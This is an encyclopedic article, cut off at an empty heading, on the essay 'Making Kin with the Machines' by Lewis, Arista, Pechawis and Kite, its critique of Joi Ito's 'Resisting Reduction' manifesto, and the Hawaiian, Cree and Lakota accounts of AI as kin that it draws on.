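# Jason Edward Lewis, "Making Kin with the Machines" and the "Resisting Reduction" essay competition

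## Joi Ito's manifesto and the essay competition

*Making Kin with the Machines* (2018), by Lewis, Arista and colleagues, draws on Hawaiian, Cree and Lakota thought and proposes that people find a place for artificial intelligence (AI) systems among their kin, instead of regarding them as mere tools. The four authors wrote the essay in reply to *Resisting Reduction* (2017), Joi Ito's manifesto against the idea of a technological Singularity. Ito was then director of the Media Lab, a research laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The essay was one of ten winners of a competition that grew out of his manifesto.

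The lead author, Jason Edward Lewis, is a digital media theorist, poet and software designer at Concordia University in Montreal, where he holds a research chair in computational media and the "Indigenous future imaginary". He is Hawaiian and Samoan, grew up in northern California, and studied cognitive science and philosophy at Stanford. He has also worked in industrial research labs. Noelani Arista is a Hawaiian historian who taught at the University of Hawaiʻi at Mānoa when the essay came out and now directs the Indigenous Studies Program at McGill University. Archer Pechawis, a Plains Cree performance and new media artist, teaches at York University in Toronto. Suzanne Kite, an Oglala Lakota artist and composer, was a doctoral student at Concordia in 2018 and now runs a centre for Indigenous AI at Bard College in New York State.

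### The manifesto's argument

Ito had long meant to write against the Singularity. In 2017 the literary agent John Brockman partly prompted him to do so by inviting him to join a group reading *The Human Use of Human Beings*, by the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener. The manifesto was online by 31 October of that year, when Boing Boing's blog post *Resisting Reduction Manifesto* (2017) summarised it. Writers usually cite it as November 2017, and the Media Lab's record gives 14 November. In December Boing Boing (2017) reported that Ito had posted a revised "1.0" version and was asking for more comments. He reposted that version on his own site as *Designing our Complex Future with Machines*. It repeats word for word the closing paragraphs that Boing Boing had quoted in October.

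Ito begins with photosynthesis. Plants turn sunlight, water and carbon dioxide into oxygen and glucose, which other organisms turn into further molecules. Scientists often call these molecules "currencies" because cells exchange them. But nature has no master currency. Each molecule is useful only to certain processes, and the output of one process becomes the input of another. Over billions of years this has produced systems that regulate themselves well enough to keep a body's temperature, or the Earth's, fairly stable. Human civilisation runs mainly on money and power, which people usually aim to accumulate. Ito thinks this makes it far simpler and far more fragile than an ecosystem. He compares companies that chase exponential financial growth to cancers, whose cells keep multiplying wherever they are, whereas a healthy cell in the wrong organ may destroy itself.

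He then turns to Silicon Valley, where he thinks the worship of growth has become "a new religion". The Singularity is a predicted point at which AI, growing exponentially, surpasses humans and transforms the human condition. Ito calls the people who expect it Singularitarians, and says they believe that the world is fully knowable and that computers can simulate it. He admits that they would reject the word "religion" and say they follow the evidence. He uses the word because he thinks a feedback loop reinforces their beliefs. People who had grown rich by using computers to solve supposedly impossible problems worked among others who thought alike, so little corrected them. He says they extrapolate from trends and take the rest on faith.

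Some Singularitarians hope for "amortality", a life that ageing does not end. Ito replies that corporations already have it, since a company lasts as long as it is solvent, and that a company is also more than the sum of its parts. If corporations are the forerunners of a superhuman intelligence, he thinks it naive to expect more computing power to solve the world's problems. He acknowledges that some Singularitarians dread the Singularity while others long for it, but he doesn't name or quote any of them, so it is hard to tell whether anyone holds quite the view he attacks.

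His most technical point concerns the shape of growth. The start of an S-curve, which rises steeply and then levels off, looks much like the start of an exponential curve, which never levels off. The standard S-curve shows why. It has the form

$$x(t) = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-r(t - t_0)}}$$

where $K$ is the ceiling, $r$ the growth rate and $t_0$ the midpoint. Well before the midpoint the exponential term in the denominator is much larger than 1, so $x(t)$ is close to $K e^{r(t - t_0)}$, which is plain exponential growth. Early data therefore cannot show which curve a process is on. Ito sides with the people who study systems and expect S-curves: nature adapts, and even pandemics run their course. (Strictly, an exponential curve never "goes vertical", as he has Singularitarians expecting; only a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date does that.)

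This argument against the Singularity is weaker than it looks. If we can't tell from early data whether there is a ceiling, we can't tell how high it is either, and AI could follow an S-curve that levels off well above human ability. Ito has a better argument in a distinction he takes from Wiener, who wrote that a person can accept progress as a fact without accepting it as an ethical principle. Someone who holds that view can reject the worship of growth whichever curve AI follows.

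Ito regards Singularity thinking as the latest case of *reduction*, the old mistake of treating a complex living system as if one measure or one computation could capture it. He gives two earlier examples. After the psychologist B. F. Skinner described how reinforcement shapes behaviour, educators designed schooling around the principle, and many schools still rely on drill, although learning scientists now think it works only for a narrow range of learning. The eugenics movement tried to "fix humanity" using a grossly simplified account of heredity, and so helped to fuel the Nazi genocide. Ito objects to applying an over-simple science to a whole society, but he doesn't want science to stop simplifying, which he calls one of its key drivers.

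The moral side of this comes from Wiener, who had warned more than sixty years earlier about organisations that use people as "cogs and levers and rods" and not as responsible human beings. He thought it mattered little that such parts were made of flesh and blood. Wiener called corporations machines of flesh and blood and automation machines of metal. Ito adds the big technology companies, as machines of bits.

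Ito differs from Wiener on the designer's place in the system. Cybernetics is the study of systems that steer themselves by feedback, as a thermostat does. In first-order cybernetics, the kind Wiener mainly described, a scientist observes the system from outside and works out what is going on, and an engineer then adjusts it. In second-order cybernetics, the observer is part of the system. Ito illustrates this with a line from the designer Kevin Slavin, who tells drivers that they are not stuck in traffic, they are traffic. He sees climate change, poverty and obesity as problems of this kind. He thinks they come partly from the tools people used on earlier problems, such as the endless pursuit of productivity, so he doubts that more resources and tighter control can solve them.

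Ito objects to the phrase "artificial intelligence" because it suggests something whose goals and methods are separate from everything around it. He proposes *extended intelligence* instead, which means seeing humans and machines as parts of one larger system. He grants that intelligent machines will have goals and methods unlike those of people, and he expects them to change whole systems as well as help individuals. He advises designers to choose "Humility over Control", which means making things that take part responsibly in systems nobody fully understands, and counting themselves among the participants. He doesn't say what a designer should do when a machine's goals conflict with those of the people around it, and humility by itself gives little guidance there.

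Such design aims for *flourishing*, by which Ito means a system's vigour and health rather than its scale or power. He suggests judging it by how creatively a system adapts, how resilient it is and how interestingly it uses its resources. He offers no way to calculate these, though this is consistent, since a single agreed index of flourishing would be another master currency.

To explain how to bring the change about, Ito draws on the systems thinker Donella Meadows, who ranked the places to intervene in a complex system. In her ranking, changing a system's parameters, or even its rules, does less than changing its goals and the paradigm behind them. Ito therefore puts his hope in culture, above all music and the arts, because, he argues, songs typically last longer than laws and carry values from person to person. He ends with three examples that encourage him. Many of his students measure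 their success in several ways at once. The priests of Ise Shrine in Japan have rebuilt it every twenty years for 1,300 years. And the IEEE, a professional association of engineers, was starting to write guidelines for AI around human wellbeing instead of economic impact. Lewis and his co-authors later cited the IEEE example as a sign that Ito still put humans at the centre.

Boing Boing was sympathetic in October 2017 but found much of the manifesto "abstract and hard to lay hands on", and tried to apply it to specific cases. The post distinguished systems that work well from systems that "fail well", meaning that people can audit them, discuss what they find and act on it together. An engineer could do more with this test than with anything in the manifesto. Airport security in the United States fails badly, because secrecy keeps the people it affects from seeing what is wrong with it.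 Free software does better because everyone can check the findings of anyone who reads the code, though nobody may ever read it.

### The competition

Ito had planned the manifesto as the first of three phases in a publishing experiment with the MIT Press. In the second phase, a revised text and essay-length replies would form an issue of the *Journal of Design and Science*, an open-access online journal run jointly by the Media Lab and the Press. The third phase was to be a printed book. The Media Lab's announcement, *JoDS Issue 3*, listed seven contributors, including Stewart Brand, founder of the *Whole Earth Catalog*, and Nicholas Negroponte, a founder of the Media Lab.

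Ito conceived the competition with Amy Brand, the director of the Press, and posted the call for essays on his site in February (Ito 2018). Anyone could send a proposal of up to 300 words, in English and on any field of inquiry, by 2 March 2018. The journal's editorial board would notify the semi-finalists on 2 April, and they would have until 1 June to write 3,000 to 5,000 words. Proposals had to engage with the manifesto and the third issue of the journal, but the rules did not require anyone to agree with Ito.

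More than 260 people entered, according to MIT News, in *Reveling in a complex, unknowable future*. The journal invited 50 of them to write full essays, according to MIT's Program in Art, Culture, and Technology. After a double-blind review, the reviewers awarded all ten available prizes. Each winning essay earned $10,000, split among four authors for *Making Kin with the Machines*. The money came from the Media Lab and a fund at the Press, so Ito's own laboratory helped to pay for one of the sharper criticisms of his manifesto. The journal published the winning essays on its site under a Creative Commons licence. The kinship essay is dated 16 July 2018, the day the judges were due to announce the results.

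The other nine winners wrote on very different subjects. Snoweria Zhang retold "Snow White" as a story about a smart mirror, and Nicky Case, who had already written for the third issue, argued for human–AI "centaurs". Sasha Costanza-Chock wrote about design justice, and Jaclyn Sawyer about what social workers could teach the builders of data systems. Cathryn Klusmeier wrote about the blurred boundaries of non-communicable disease, Gary Zhexi Zhang about the appeal of decentralised systems, and Vafa Ghazavi about justice in complex systems. Kat Holmes and Molly McCue wrote about the role of myth in making AI, and Heidi Therese Dangelmaier about an end to reductionism "according to girls".

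### Two versions of the book

MIT News had said the printed volume would appear in 2019. Booksellers list *Resisting Reduction* (2020), edited by Ito, as a 224-page paperback published on 4 February 2020. It contained the manifesto and nine responses, all the winning essays except Dangelmaier's. The French bookseller Eyrolles dates Ito's *Resisting Reduction* (2019) earlier, to 23 September 2019.

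The MIT Press seems to have printed some copies. On the second-hand marketplace behind AbeBooks' *Resisting Reduction* listing, one American dealer offers more than twenty copies with the ink mark that the book trade puts on unsold stock. This is good evidence, but not proof, because dealers often reuse stock descriptions. The German bookseller Lehmanns lists Ito's *Resisting Reduction* as out of print, with no new edition.

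On 5 October 2021 the Press published a different book, *Against Reduction*, by Arista, Costanza-Chock and colleagues. It has no named editor. Kate Darling, who studies how people relate to robots, wrote the introduction. The contents page lists seven of the ten winning essays, with *Making Kin with the Machines* first. The book omits the essays by Case, by Holmes and McCue, and by Dangelmaier. Ito's manifesto, which had given the earlier volume its title, became the appendix.

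Ito left MIT between the competition and the second book. He resigned as director of the Media Lab and as a professor on 7 September 2019 (Associated Press, *Director of MIT's Media Lab steps down over Epstein ties*, 2019). The day before, *The New Yorker* had revealed that the lab had a deeper fundraising relationship with Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and convicted sex offender, than it had acknowledged, and that it had tried to conceal this. Ito had said that Epstein gave $525,000 to the Media Lab and $1.2 million to Ito's investment funds.

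Ito's name was on the cover of the first book but not the later one. His resignation could explain the change, since the dates fit, but neither the Associated Press report nor the publisher's description of the later book links the two. The description of *Against Reduction* still credits "a widely read manifesto by Joi Ito" as the inspiration, but it is milder than the blurb for the first volume. It omits the attack on Silicon Valley's "cult of technology" and accepts that people need not always resist reduction, because simplifying helps them to interpret complicated situations. The subtitle also changed, from *Designing Our Complex Future with Machines* to *Designing a Human Future with Machines*, even though the later book's first chapter objects to putting humans at the centre.

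## How the essay answers Ito

The objection to putting humans at the centre comes in the essay's opening and closing parts, which the four authors wrote together as "we". Arista, Pechawis and Kite each wrote one of the parts in between. In a 2022 interview on the podcast The Good Robot, *Jason Edward Lewis on Indigenous Work in AI*, Lewis said that he and Kite had been reading about kinship with non-humans and about Indigenous epistemologies, the ways of knowing that particular Indigenous peoples hold. Arista then approached him about the competition, and they brought in Pechawis. Lewis did not object to the call for essays, and he remembered Ito as encouraging people to think critically about AI and its "universalizing tendencies".

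### What the authors accept and reject

Lewis and colleagues agree with Ito that everything is interconnected, though they point out that Indigenous people have been saying so for millennia. They also approve of his use of Wiener's warning against treating human beings as tools, but they think he doesn't go far enough. They find a "stubborn Enlightenment conceit" at the heart of the manifesto, the idea that people should put human flourishing first, and they reject it in their opening sentence: "Man is neither height nor centre of creation."

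In the interview with The Good Robot, Lewis said he blames the Enlightenment because it and the Scientific Revolution each claimed to offer the only acceptable system of belief, and so displaced other ways of knowing. He said that it is hard to talk rationally in English about learning from non-humans, and that anyone who mentions a conversation with the fish sounds either spiritual or like a "kook". His criticism was therefore aimed at much more than Ito, whom the essay presents as trying to escape this tradition and not quite succeeding.

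The argument in "Making Kin with the Machines" rests on interconnection and on the further premise that relationships bring duties. The second premise is necessary because a farmer depends on the bacteria in the soil, but it doesn't follow that the farmer owes them anything. Lewis and colleagues take this premise from Vine Deloria Jr., a Dakota philosopher. In the account of respect they quote, people discipline themselves to act responsibly toward other forms of life and seek "communications and covenants" with them on terms that suit both sides. Someone who accepts this will ask where any new being fits among existing relationships, and Lewis and colleagues ask this about AI.

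"Making Kin with the Machines" calls Ito's extended intelligence "doggedly narrow" and proposes an extended *circle of relationships*, a network of human and non-human kin to whom one owes respect and reciprocity. This circle would include network daemons (programs that run in the background), robot dogs, "weak" AI and eventually "strong" AI, by which Pechawis means machines that experience consciousness. Lewis and his co-authors want humans, as a species, to learn to treat these new kin with respect, and not as tools or slaves.

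These proposals answer different questions, though. Ito says that intelligence is spread across people and machines, while the four authors ask to whom people have obligations. A person could accept both proposals, or could believe that intelligence is spread across a network but that people have no obligations to most of it. The authors are right that Ito's idea doesn't settle their question, but he didn't offer it for that purpose.

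Lewis later gave another reason for not calling AI a tool, which doesn't depend on whether machines matter for their own sake. Garcia, in *There Is No "Artificial" Intelligence*, reports his view that people who see AI as a tool stop thinking of it as "a product of human effort", which lets them hand responsibility to the machine. Treating AI as kin would not obviously prevent this, because people usually blame a tool's user rather than the tool. A company could shift blame at least as easily onto an AI it had presented as a relative.

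"Making Kin with the Machines" stresses that there is no single Indigenous epistemology, and none of its authors claims to speak for a community. It also acknowledges that people are a long way from building AI with the full intelligence of humans, and further still from building conscious machines. A covenant needs another party who can agree to it, so in 2018 the half of Deloria's account of respect that calls for covenants was mostly a plan for later.

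Lewis and colleagues have more difficulty with scale. They write that in Indigenous epistemologies, abstraction is not a higher form of thought, because knowledge comes from living in a particular territory. Yet they end by hoping to turn accounts from particular places into general guidelines for relationships with AI. They say they don't know whether this is possible, "but we must try". It is hard to see how anyone could write such guidelines without some of the abstraction they distrust. They also leave open how people whose knowledge depends on being on the land should understand cyberspace and claim a place in it.

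The essay's last sentence replaces the priority of human flourishing with the claim that "We flourish only when all of our kin flourish." Taken literally, this means that no one flourishes unless every relative does, and the authors don't say what to do when relatives' interests conflict. Pechawis's examples of AI include a military system that runs autonomous killing machines. If that system is kin, people need to know what flourishing would mean for it before they can want it to flourish. The essay's closing sentence works better as a rejection of flourishing at others' expense than as a rule for deciding between relatives.

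### Does Ito put humans at the centre?

"Making Kin with the Machines" says that anthropocentrism, the treatment of humans as the centre or measure of what matters, "permeates" Ito's manifesto. The essay says this is perhaps clearest where Ito approves of the IEEE's plan to write design guidelines for AI around human well-being. It adds emphasis to his words but cuts his sentence short. Ito praises guidelines built "around human wellbeing instead of around economic impact". He was contrasting people with profit, but the shortened quotation makes him appear to prefer people to everything else.

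Ito revised the manifesto to at least version 1.2, but a difference between versions probably doesn't explain the cut. The contrast is in version 1.0, and Ito (2018) repeats it in *The Practice of Change*, his Keio University doctoral dissertation, with one small change: "instead of simply around economic impact".

Ito's use of "flourishing" also counts against the charge. He applies the word to systems of every size, from microbes to whole societies, and the phrase "human flourishing" doesn't occur in version 1.0. He ends by hoping that "we" can flourish "in harmony with Nature rather than through the control of it". A reader could fairly complain that "we" still means humans, but Ito isn't asking the rest of nature to serve them.

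However, people close to the project read the manifesto as being about humans. The publisher of the volume that Ito edited describes the manifesto as an essay "about human flourishing in an age of machine intelligence". Ito also used the phrase "human flourishing" in June 2018, when the Media Lab and the IEEE's standards association announced a Council on Extended Intelligence. In the announcement, which he reprints in the dissertation, he says the council should ensure that AI tools benefit "people and the planet". One of its first projects was to redefine prosperity in a way that values "human flourishing and natural ecosystems". Ito thus cares about more than humans, but he still treats machines as tools, without considering what might be good for them.

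The same gap appears in Ito's fuller account of extended intelligence, which he wrote with Kevin Slavin in 2016 and reused in the dissertation. They describe a network of "bits, atoms, cells and circuits" in which every part does what it does best and is "fungible in many ways". Something is fungible if another of its kind can replace it, as one banknote can replace another. Relatives can't be replaced this way, even by someone of equal ability. The passage is better evidence for the complaint in "Making Kin with the Machines" than the sentence chosen for the essay, though it suggests a different diagnosis. It treats cells as being as replaceable as circuits, so it puts the system at the centre rather than humans. It also fits awkwardly with Wiener's warning about people as "cogs and levers".

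The charge is therefore partly right. Ito doesn't make human benefit the only measure of AI, and the essay's main quotation misrepresents him on that point. But he does ask machines to take part "responsibly" in larger systems without considering whether anyone has responsibilities to them. Whether this is a fault depends on whether people can have responsibilities to machines, and the opening and closing parts of the essay assume that they can.

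### Singularitarians and colonisers

"Making Kin with the Machines" accepts Ito's attack on the Singularity and adds to it. In her part of the essay, Arista prefers "multiplicities" to "singularities". This is partly a pun, because the Singularity is named after the mathematical term for a point where a quantity becomes infinite or undefined, not after the ordinary sense of being single. But she also objects to any single measure of a good life, which is close to Ito's objection to a master currency.

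In their joint conclusion, Lewis and colleagues make a much harsher comparison. They quote Ito's line about Singularitarians finding the world "knowable", and see "striking parallels" between this outlook and the biases of those who colonised North America and the Pacific and enslaved millions of Black people. They think Singularitarians want to use AI's abilities to benefit "their tribe first and foremost". The authors add that their own communities know what it is like when outsiders erase their ways of thinking, and when scientists and preachers declare them non-human. They argue that treating human-like beings as slaves also debases the master's other relationships.

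Part of this is persuasive. Someone who is sure that one method can capture the whole world has little reason to listen to people who understand it differently. But the quoted passage is about what Singularitarians think they can know and doesn't mention whom they want to benefit. "Making Kin with the Machines" takes its whole portrait of Singularitarians from Ito, who names none in the manifesto. In the dissertation, Ito credits the writer Vernor Vinge with the term and Ray Kurzweil with expanding on it in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), but his description of the believers is otherwise almost the same.

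In a column that July on transhumanism, a closely related movement that aims to overcome ageing and other human limits through technology, Ito (2018) did quote a proponent, the philosopher Nikola Danaylov. Danaylov's manifesto says that everyone must respect the autonomy and rights "of all sentience throughout the universe", including non-human animals and "any future AI". This is nearly the opposite of putting one's tribe first. Danaylov also promises AI more than Ito does in his own manifesto, but he bases that promise on sentience, whereas "Making Kin with the Machines" starts from relationships.

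One manifesto can't represent a whole movement, and colonisers also professed universal principles. Danaylov also wrote that transhumanists had "only biology to lose", a line that Ito found a little scary. When Ito asked about it, Danaylov replied that his position had become more subtle since then. Ito thought many of Danaylov's peers were as radical as ever, and asked whether only the wealthy would get to live forever. That worry supports the parallel in "Making Kin with the Machines" better than anything the essay quotes. Ito also knew these circles well, and in his early twenties had dreamed of uploading his brain to a computer network. But the essay still relies on one former enthusiast for its account of a group it compares to slaveholders.

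### Pechawis on the risks of AI

In his part of the essay, Pechawis expects powerful AI but isn't worried about it "going Skynet", a reference to the system that tries to wipe out humanity in the *Terminator* films. He worries instead about "anonymous hyper-intelligences" that carry out the social, economic and military strategies of governments and corporations. He expects these systems to act on the same values that led to the genocide of Indigenous peoples and brought the world close to environmental collapse. They would repeat their creators' mistakes with greater consequences and "even less public accountability".

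Pechawis thinks these values get into AI through the people who build it. He says each AI would differ depending on its purpose, its programming language and the team's coding style, but above all on the developers' cultural assumptions. In his scenario, the danger comes from machines that do what their owners want, so better methods for making AI obedient would not help and might make things worse. Ito has a similar worry about corporations, which he sees as machines that pursue growth regardless of the consequences.

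Pechawis gives no argument for dismissing the rogue AI, though, and both dangers could be real. Kite has since suggested that the two dangers have the same cause. She told Garcia that people who build AI "in a completely good way" need not fear that a "cyborg monster" will murder everyone. That seems too optimistic, since builders with good values can still make a system that behaves in ways they didn't intend.

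As a remedy, Pechawis proposes that Indigenous people develop AI themselves, using programming languages grounded in their own cultures. But he notes that they make up about 5 percent of Canada's population and 2 percent of the United States', so even in the best case they would build only a tiny fraction of the world's AI. His fallback is to offer self-aware AIs a way into Indigenous languages and cultures. But he expects many such AIs to have no contact with the general public. The ones he fears most, working anonymously for states and companies, would probably be among them.

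### Ito's article in *Wired*

Ito seems never to have replied to the essay directly, but on 30 July 2018, two weeks after it appeared, *Wired* published his *Why Westerners fear robots and the Japanese do not*, in which he rejects a human-centred outlook outright. He asks whether people have any right to exploit animals, tools or robots "simply because we're human and they are not". He thinks "humanity" has become a privileged class that people use to justify oppressing everything outside it.

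Ito draws on Shinto, the indigenous religion of Japan, which holds that spirits live in everything, including rocks and tools. He suggests that the Western fear of robots may come partly from slaveholders' fear that the people they oppressed would overthrow them. Replacing oppressed humans with oppressed machines, he argues, would leave the same dysfunctional order in place. He wants people to start thinking about what rights robots deserve, if any, and recommends "primitive" belief systems (the quotation marks are his) as a good place to begin. He also cites Kate Darling's evidence that people sympathise even with robots that feel nothing. In one of her cases, a US military officer stopped a test of a legged mine-clearing robot because he thought the test was inhumane.

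This is much closer to the essay than the manifesto was, but Ito doesn't name the essay, and he had other sources for these ideas. He credits the argument about Shinto to a Japanese professor he heard at a meeting in the late 1980s. In a footnote to version 1.0 of the manifesto, he had already contrasted Western dualism with "Eastern" thought and said someone could write an essay about it. In the dissertation, which he defended in June, he also describes Shinto, Maori and Native American cultures as "flourishing together with nature".

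Ito still recommends extended intelligence in the article, so he evidently saw no conflict between it and respect for machines. His cultural explanation is weaker than his moral argument. He calls Shinto Japan's official national religion, but Japan has had no official religion since the Second World War. Before then, the state promoted Shinto while colonising Korea and Taiwan, so a belief that everything has a spirit didn't stop people from exploiting one another.

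## Hawaiian, Cree and Lakota accounts of AI as kin

Lewis and his colleagues don't claim to speak for their communities, and before the three first-person parts they invite their elders and knowledge-keepers to correct them. In 2022 Lewis told The Good Robot that he laughed at the idea of representing "Hawaiian perspectives". He said Pechawis was likewise giving his own experience as a Cree person. Pechawis's account therefore doesn't carry the authority of the Cree people, and a Cree reader can disagree with it without refuting it.

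The parts are labelled only "Author 2", "Author 3" and "Author 4". In byline order these are Arista, Pechawis and Kite, and the contents fit this order. Author 2 describes a Facebook project that Arista's biography lists among her works, Author 3 writes as a Plains Cree person, and Author 4 names as a grandfather a man Kite elsewhere calls her grandfather. Lewis, the first author, has no part of his own, and "Making Kin with the Machines" doesn't explain why. He grew up in an adoptive family and only began returning to Hawaiian culture in 2014, according to the Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group's *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Position Paper* (2020), a collection he edited after two workshops in Honolulu. He may have preferred to leave the Hawaiian part to Arista, who works in the Hawaiian-language archives.

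### Arista on land, balance and power

Arista builds her part around a pun on *ʻāina*, the Hawaiian word for land, which she writes *ʻĀIna* so that the letters "AI" stand out. She suggests that people treat AI as they would treat everything that nourishes and supports them. The pun is serious, since she describes layered meaning (*kaona*) as the normal way of thinking among the peoples of the Pacific.

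The story of Hāloa shows what it means to treat something as one treats land. Wākea, the sky, and his daughter Hoʻohōkūikalani, who made the stars, had a stillborn child called Hāloa. *Kalo*, or taro, the staple food of the Hawaiian people, grew from his buried body. Their second child took the same name. By feeding this younger brother, the first Hāloa fed every generation that followed, and his name, "long breath", also stands for the life he gives them. Hawaiians still pound taro into poi, and out of respect for Hāloa they avoid arguing when it is on the table.

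In this story people eat their elder brother, so kinship can't rule out use. That softens the contrast between kin and tools in the jointly written parts of the essay, since Hawaiians' duties to taro concern how they grow and eat it. But taro is kin by descent, and AI has no place in that genealogy. Arista connects the two through the pun *ʻĀIna*, which suggests the comparison but doesn't prove it. The term is easier to defend as a goal for designers than as a description of existing systems. Designers could try to build systems that sustain people as land does.

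Arista judges whether a relationship is going well by *pono*, which covers what is correct, balanced and beneficial. King Kamehameha III used the word in 1843, when he marked the restoration of Hawaiian rule by declaring that righteousness perpetuates the life of the land. Arista calls pono an "index and measure", but it covers the health of land and people together, and she says Hawaiian ideas make it hard to reduce pono "to a measure of one". An AI system that enriched its owner but damaged the land would not be pono, however large the gain. Decisions also had to secure health and abundance for later generations. Pono is less helpful for choosing between two systems that each benefit some people and harm others, and Arista doesn't say how to weigh such cases.

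*Mana* means power, life force and prestige. Arista thinks of it as something people and AI could exchange, and asks what mana AI might have in relation to people. She argues that when developers imagine AI as a tool or a slave, only they gain mana and wealth. In her view, this upsets the balance among humans and between humans and AI, and threatens what the earth can sustain. Her claim about humans is easier to check, because an observer can trace who gains money and influence from an AI system without knowing whether the system has mana.

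In 2015 Arista began a two-year project, the Facebook group "365 Days of Aloha", to explain what *aloha* means beyond the tourist industry's "love, hello and goodbye". She planned to share a word a day, but the definitions needed much more context. Imagining that she was "training a virtual audience", she added songs, chants, hula and recordings. She also asked for corrections to her own mistranslations. She concludes that teachers also learn from those they teach, and that people are not above learning from new things such as AI. If people need this much context to understand *aloha*, a machine that has only dictionary definitions will probably misunderstand it, a difficulty that Arista doesn't pursue.

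Arista also does not want to put all Hawaiian knowledge online. She wrote in *I ka wā ma mua, ka wā ma hope*, after the first of the Honolulu workshops in 2019, that she wanted to guard knowledge as her ancestors did, under the restrictions known as *kapu*, because incorrect versions spread so quickly in digital form.

### Pechawis on Cree kinship

Pechawis takes some science fiction premises for granted, including conscious machines and avatars that let them mix with humans. His central term is *wahkohtawin* (also spelled *wahkohtowin* in the essay), which means kinship within and beyond the immediate family, or the state of being related to others. He says his grasp of Cree understanding is imperfect and that he relied heavily on Keith Goulet, a keeper of the language. Goulet, a Swampy Cree-Métis educator, taught Saskatchewan's first university-level Cree classes and became the province's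 first Aboriginal cabinet minister in 1992 (Prefontaine, *Goulet, Keith (1946-)*).

The Plains Cree language divides everything into animate and inanimate. Pechawis stresses that neither class is better and that the line between them can move. Certain toys, for example, become animate when a child plays with them. A record player is animate, but a record, a radio and a television set are not. This is weak evidence about what Cree speakers believe, because grammatical classes often don't match beliefs. The German word for "girl" is neuter, but German speakers don't believe that girls have no sex. Pechawis's argument doesn't depend on the grammar reflecting belief, though. He says that all things, animate or inanimate, have a place in the circle of kinship, so a machine would belong whichever class it was in.

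In early 2018 he and his wife gave a dinner for friends from several nations, most of them Native, and he raised the idea of accepting AIs as kin. Most of the guests opposed it, and the vehemence of some surprised him. One later explained by email that AI "has been advanced already as exploitative, capitalist technology". This objection is about who makes AI and why, so a guest could hold it and still believe that machines have spirits.

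Goulet reacted differently. When Pechawis phoned to ask him whether Cree people would accept AIs into the circle, he went straight to how they would address one. A younger AI would be *nisîmis*, "my younger brother or sister", and an older one could be *nimis*, "my older sister". When Pechawis asked whether he would accept one himself, Goulet thought about it and said "yes, but with a proviso". He explained that, like most people, he would treat a baby giraffe differently from his baby grandchild. He also thought many Cree people would flatly refuse to accept AIs.

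Pechawis infers that acceptance depends on several factors, above all how human, or perhaps how natural, the newcomer seems. The giraffe example doesn't support naturalness as a factor, since a giraffe is as natural as a grandchild. Goulet seems to have meant instead that a being can be a relative without being owed what a grandchild is owed. If so, his reservation was more about how to treat AI kin than about whether to have them. That answer is more useful than a plain yes, because it would let someone call an AI a relative and still save the grandchild first in a fire.

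The essay's only evidence of opinion beyond its authors comes from a dinner party and a phone call. That is too little to show what Cree people think, and most of it goes against the proposal. Pechawis reports this candidly and says his guests were right to have doubts, but he still ends by writing that Cree understanding "tells us these machines are our kin". His sources don't support a claim that firm, since Goulet set a condition and most of the guests said no.

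If people accept AIs as kin, Pechawis thinks the next step is to include them in cultural life, perhaps even in sacred ceremonies. He asks, but doesn't answer, whether an AI would gain a spirit on becoming self-aware or whether simpler machines already have spirits, as many objects do. He also leaves open whether AIs would share the human spirit world or have their own.

Pechawis calls his plan for Indigenous programming languages an "indigenized development environment", a pun on the integrated development environment (IDE) in which programmers write code. He doesn't describe what would make a programming language Cree. The small number of Indigenous developers limits such work, and so does the software they have to build on. At the second Honolulu workshop, an all-Indigenous team, including Arista, spent five days on a prototype app called Hua Kiʻi, which was meant to recognise objects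 and supply the Hawaiian words for them. The Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group reports that the team still had to deal with existing software modules based on non-Indigenous models of language use.

### Kite on spirits, stones and mines

Kite asks how anyone could form relations with AI without an ontology, an account of which beings exist and which can be relations. She thinks the Western account is the wrong place to start because it treats humans and non-humans as resources to exploit. She quotes Deloria: "Any damn fool can treat a living thing as if it were a machine". Deloria's insult relies on a distinction between living things and machines, which Kite rejects. She argues that if an ontology allows even one object to be enslaved, no entity is safe.

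People have moved the line between persons and things to suit themselves, and the authors' own peoples suffered for it. But a line that people can abuse may still be in the right place, and people have to use some things. Kite's later work shows that she doesn't object to using things. Her chapter for the Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group, written in discussion with relatives and a colleague, describes how the builder of a Lakota sweat lodge cuts sixteen willows but offers tobacco in return.

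Kite's model for making new relatives is the Lakota *huŋká* ceremony, which joins two people who need not share any ancestry. It gives her a way to think of AI as kin even though AI and humans have no common ancestors. According to the ethnographer J. R. Walker, whom Kite quotes, anyone who wants to take part should consider whether they can provide the feasts, give all their possessions for the occasion, and ask family and friends to give too. The ceremony is for humans, and Kite borrows only its principle of reciprocity. In March 2026 she told the magazine Chronogram that she considers reciprocity, which she described as giving more than one takes, the most important Indigenous ethical value. A company that sold an AI "friend" by subscription would go against this principle, because it would profit from the relationship. It is less clear what an AI could give in return, or whether it would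 have to.

Kite says that in Lakota cosmology a powerful entity, Tákuškaŋškaŋ, gives breath (*niyá*) and spirit (*šiču*), and the spirits come from the stars. Humans can see spirits in other entities, draw them out and even bribe them, but they can't create them. So a machine couldn't wake up by itself, and an inventor couldn't give it life, as often happens in science fiction. Kite leaves open whether machines already contain spirits that came from elsewhere. No test of a machine's behaviour would obviously settle this, which is a weakness if one wants to know which machines to respect, though Kite doesn't think respect should wait for a test.

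The Lakota word *wakȟáŋ* means sacred or holy, and Kite also explains it as "that which cannot be understood". George Sword, an Oglala Lakota holy man, called it the basis of kinship among humans and between humans and non-humans. For Kite, people can have duties to something they will never understand. This reverses a common order of argument, in which people first find out what a being is like and then decide what they owe it.

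Kite bases her most concrete argument on stones. Her grandfather, Standing Cloud, described the stones in his hand as ancestors who would speak through him to help people. AI consists of both code and materials from the earth, so Kite concludes that anyone who forms a relationship with AI also forms one with "the mines and the stones". In *Handdreamers’ Role in the Reforming of the Pupil* (2026), she put it more bluntly: "computers are just melted stones". Garcia gives the example of coltan, a metal ore used in electronics. She writes that people who see it only as a resource can ignore the wars and abuses that accompany its mining.

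Someone who doesn't believe that stones speak can still accept most of what follows from the Lakota account, including that miners deserve fair treatment and that companies should repair the land they dig up. The account adds a duty to the stone itself. On Kite's view, a company can't have a good relationship with AI if it is kind to the software but ignores where the hardware came from.

### Who qualifies as kin?

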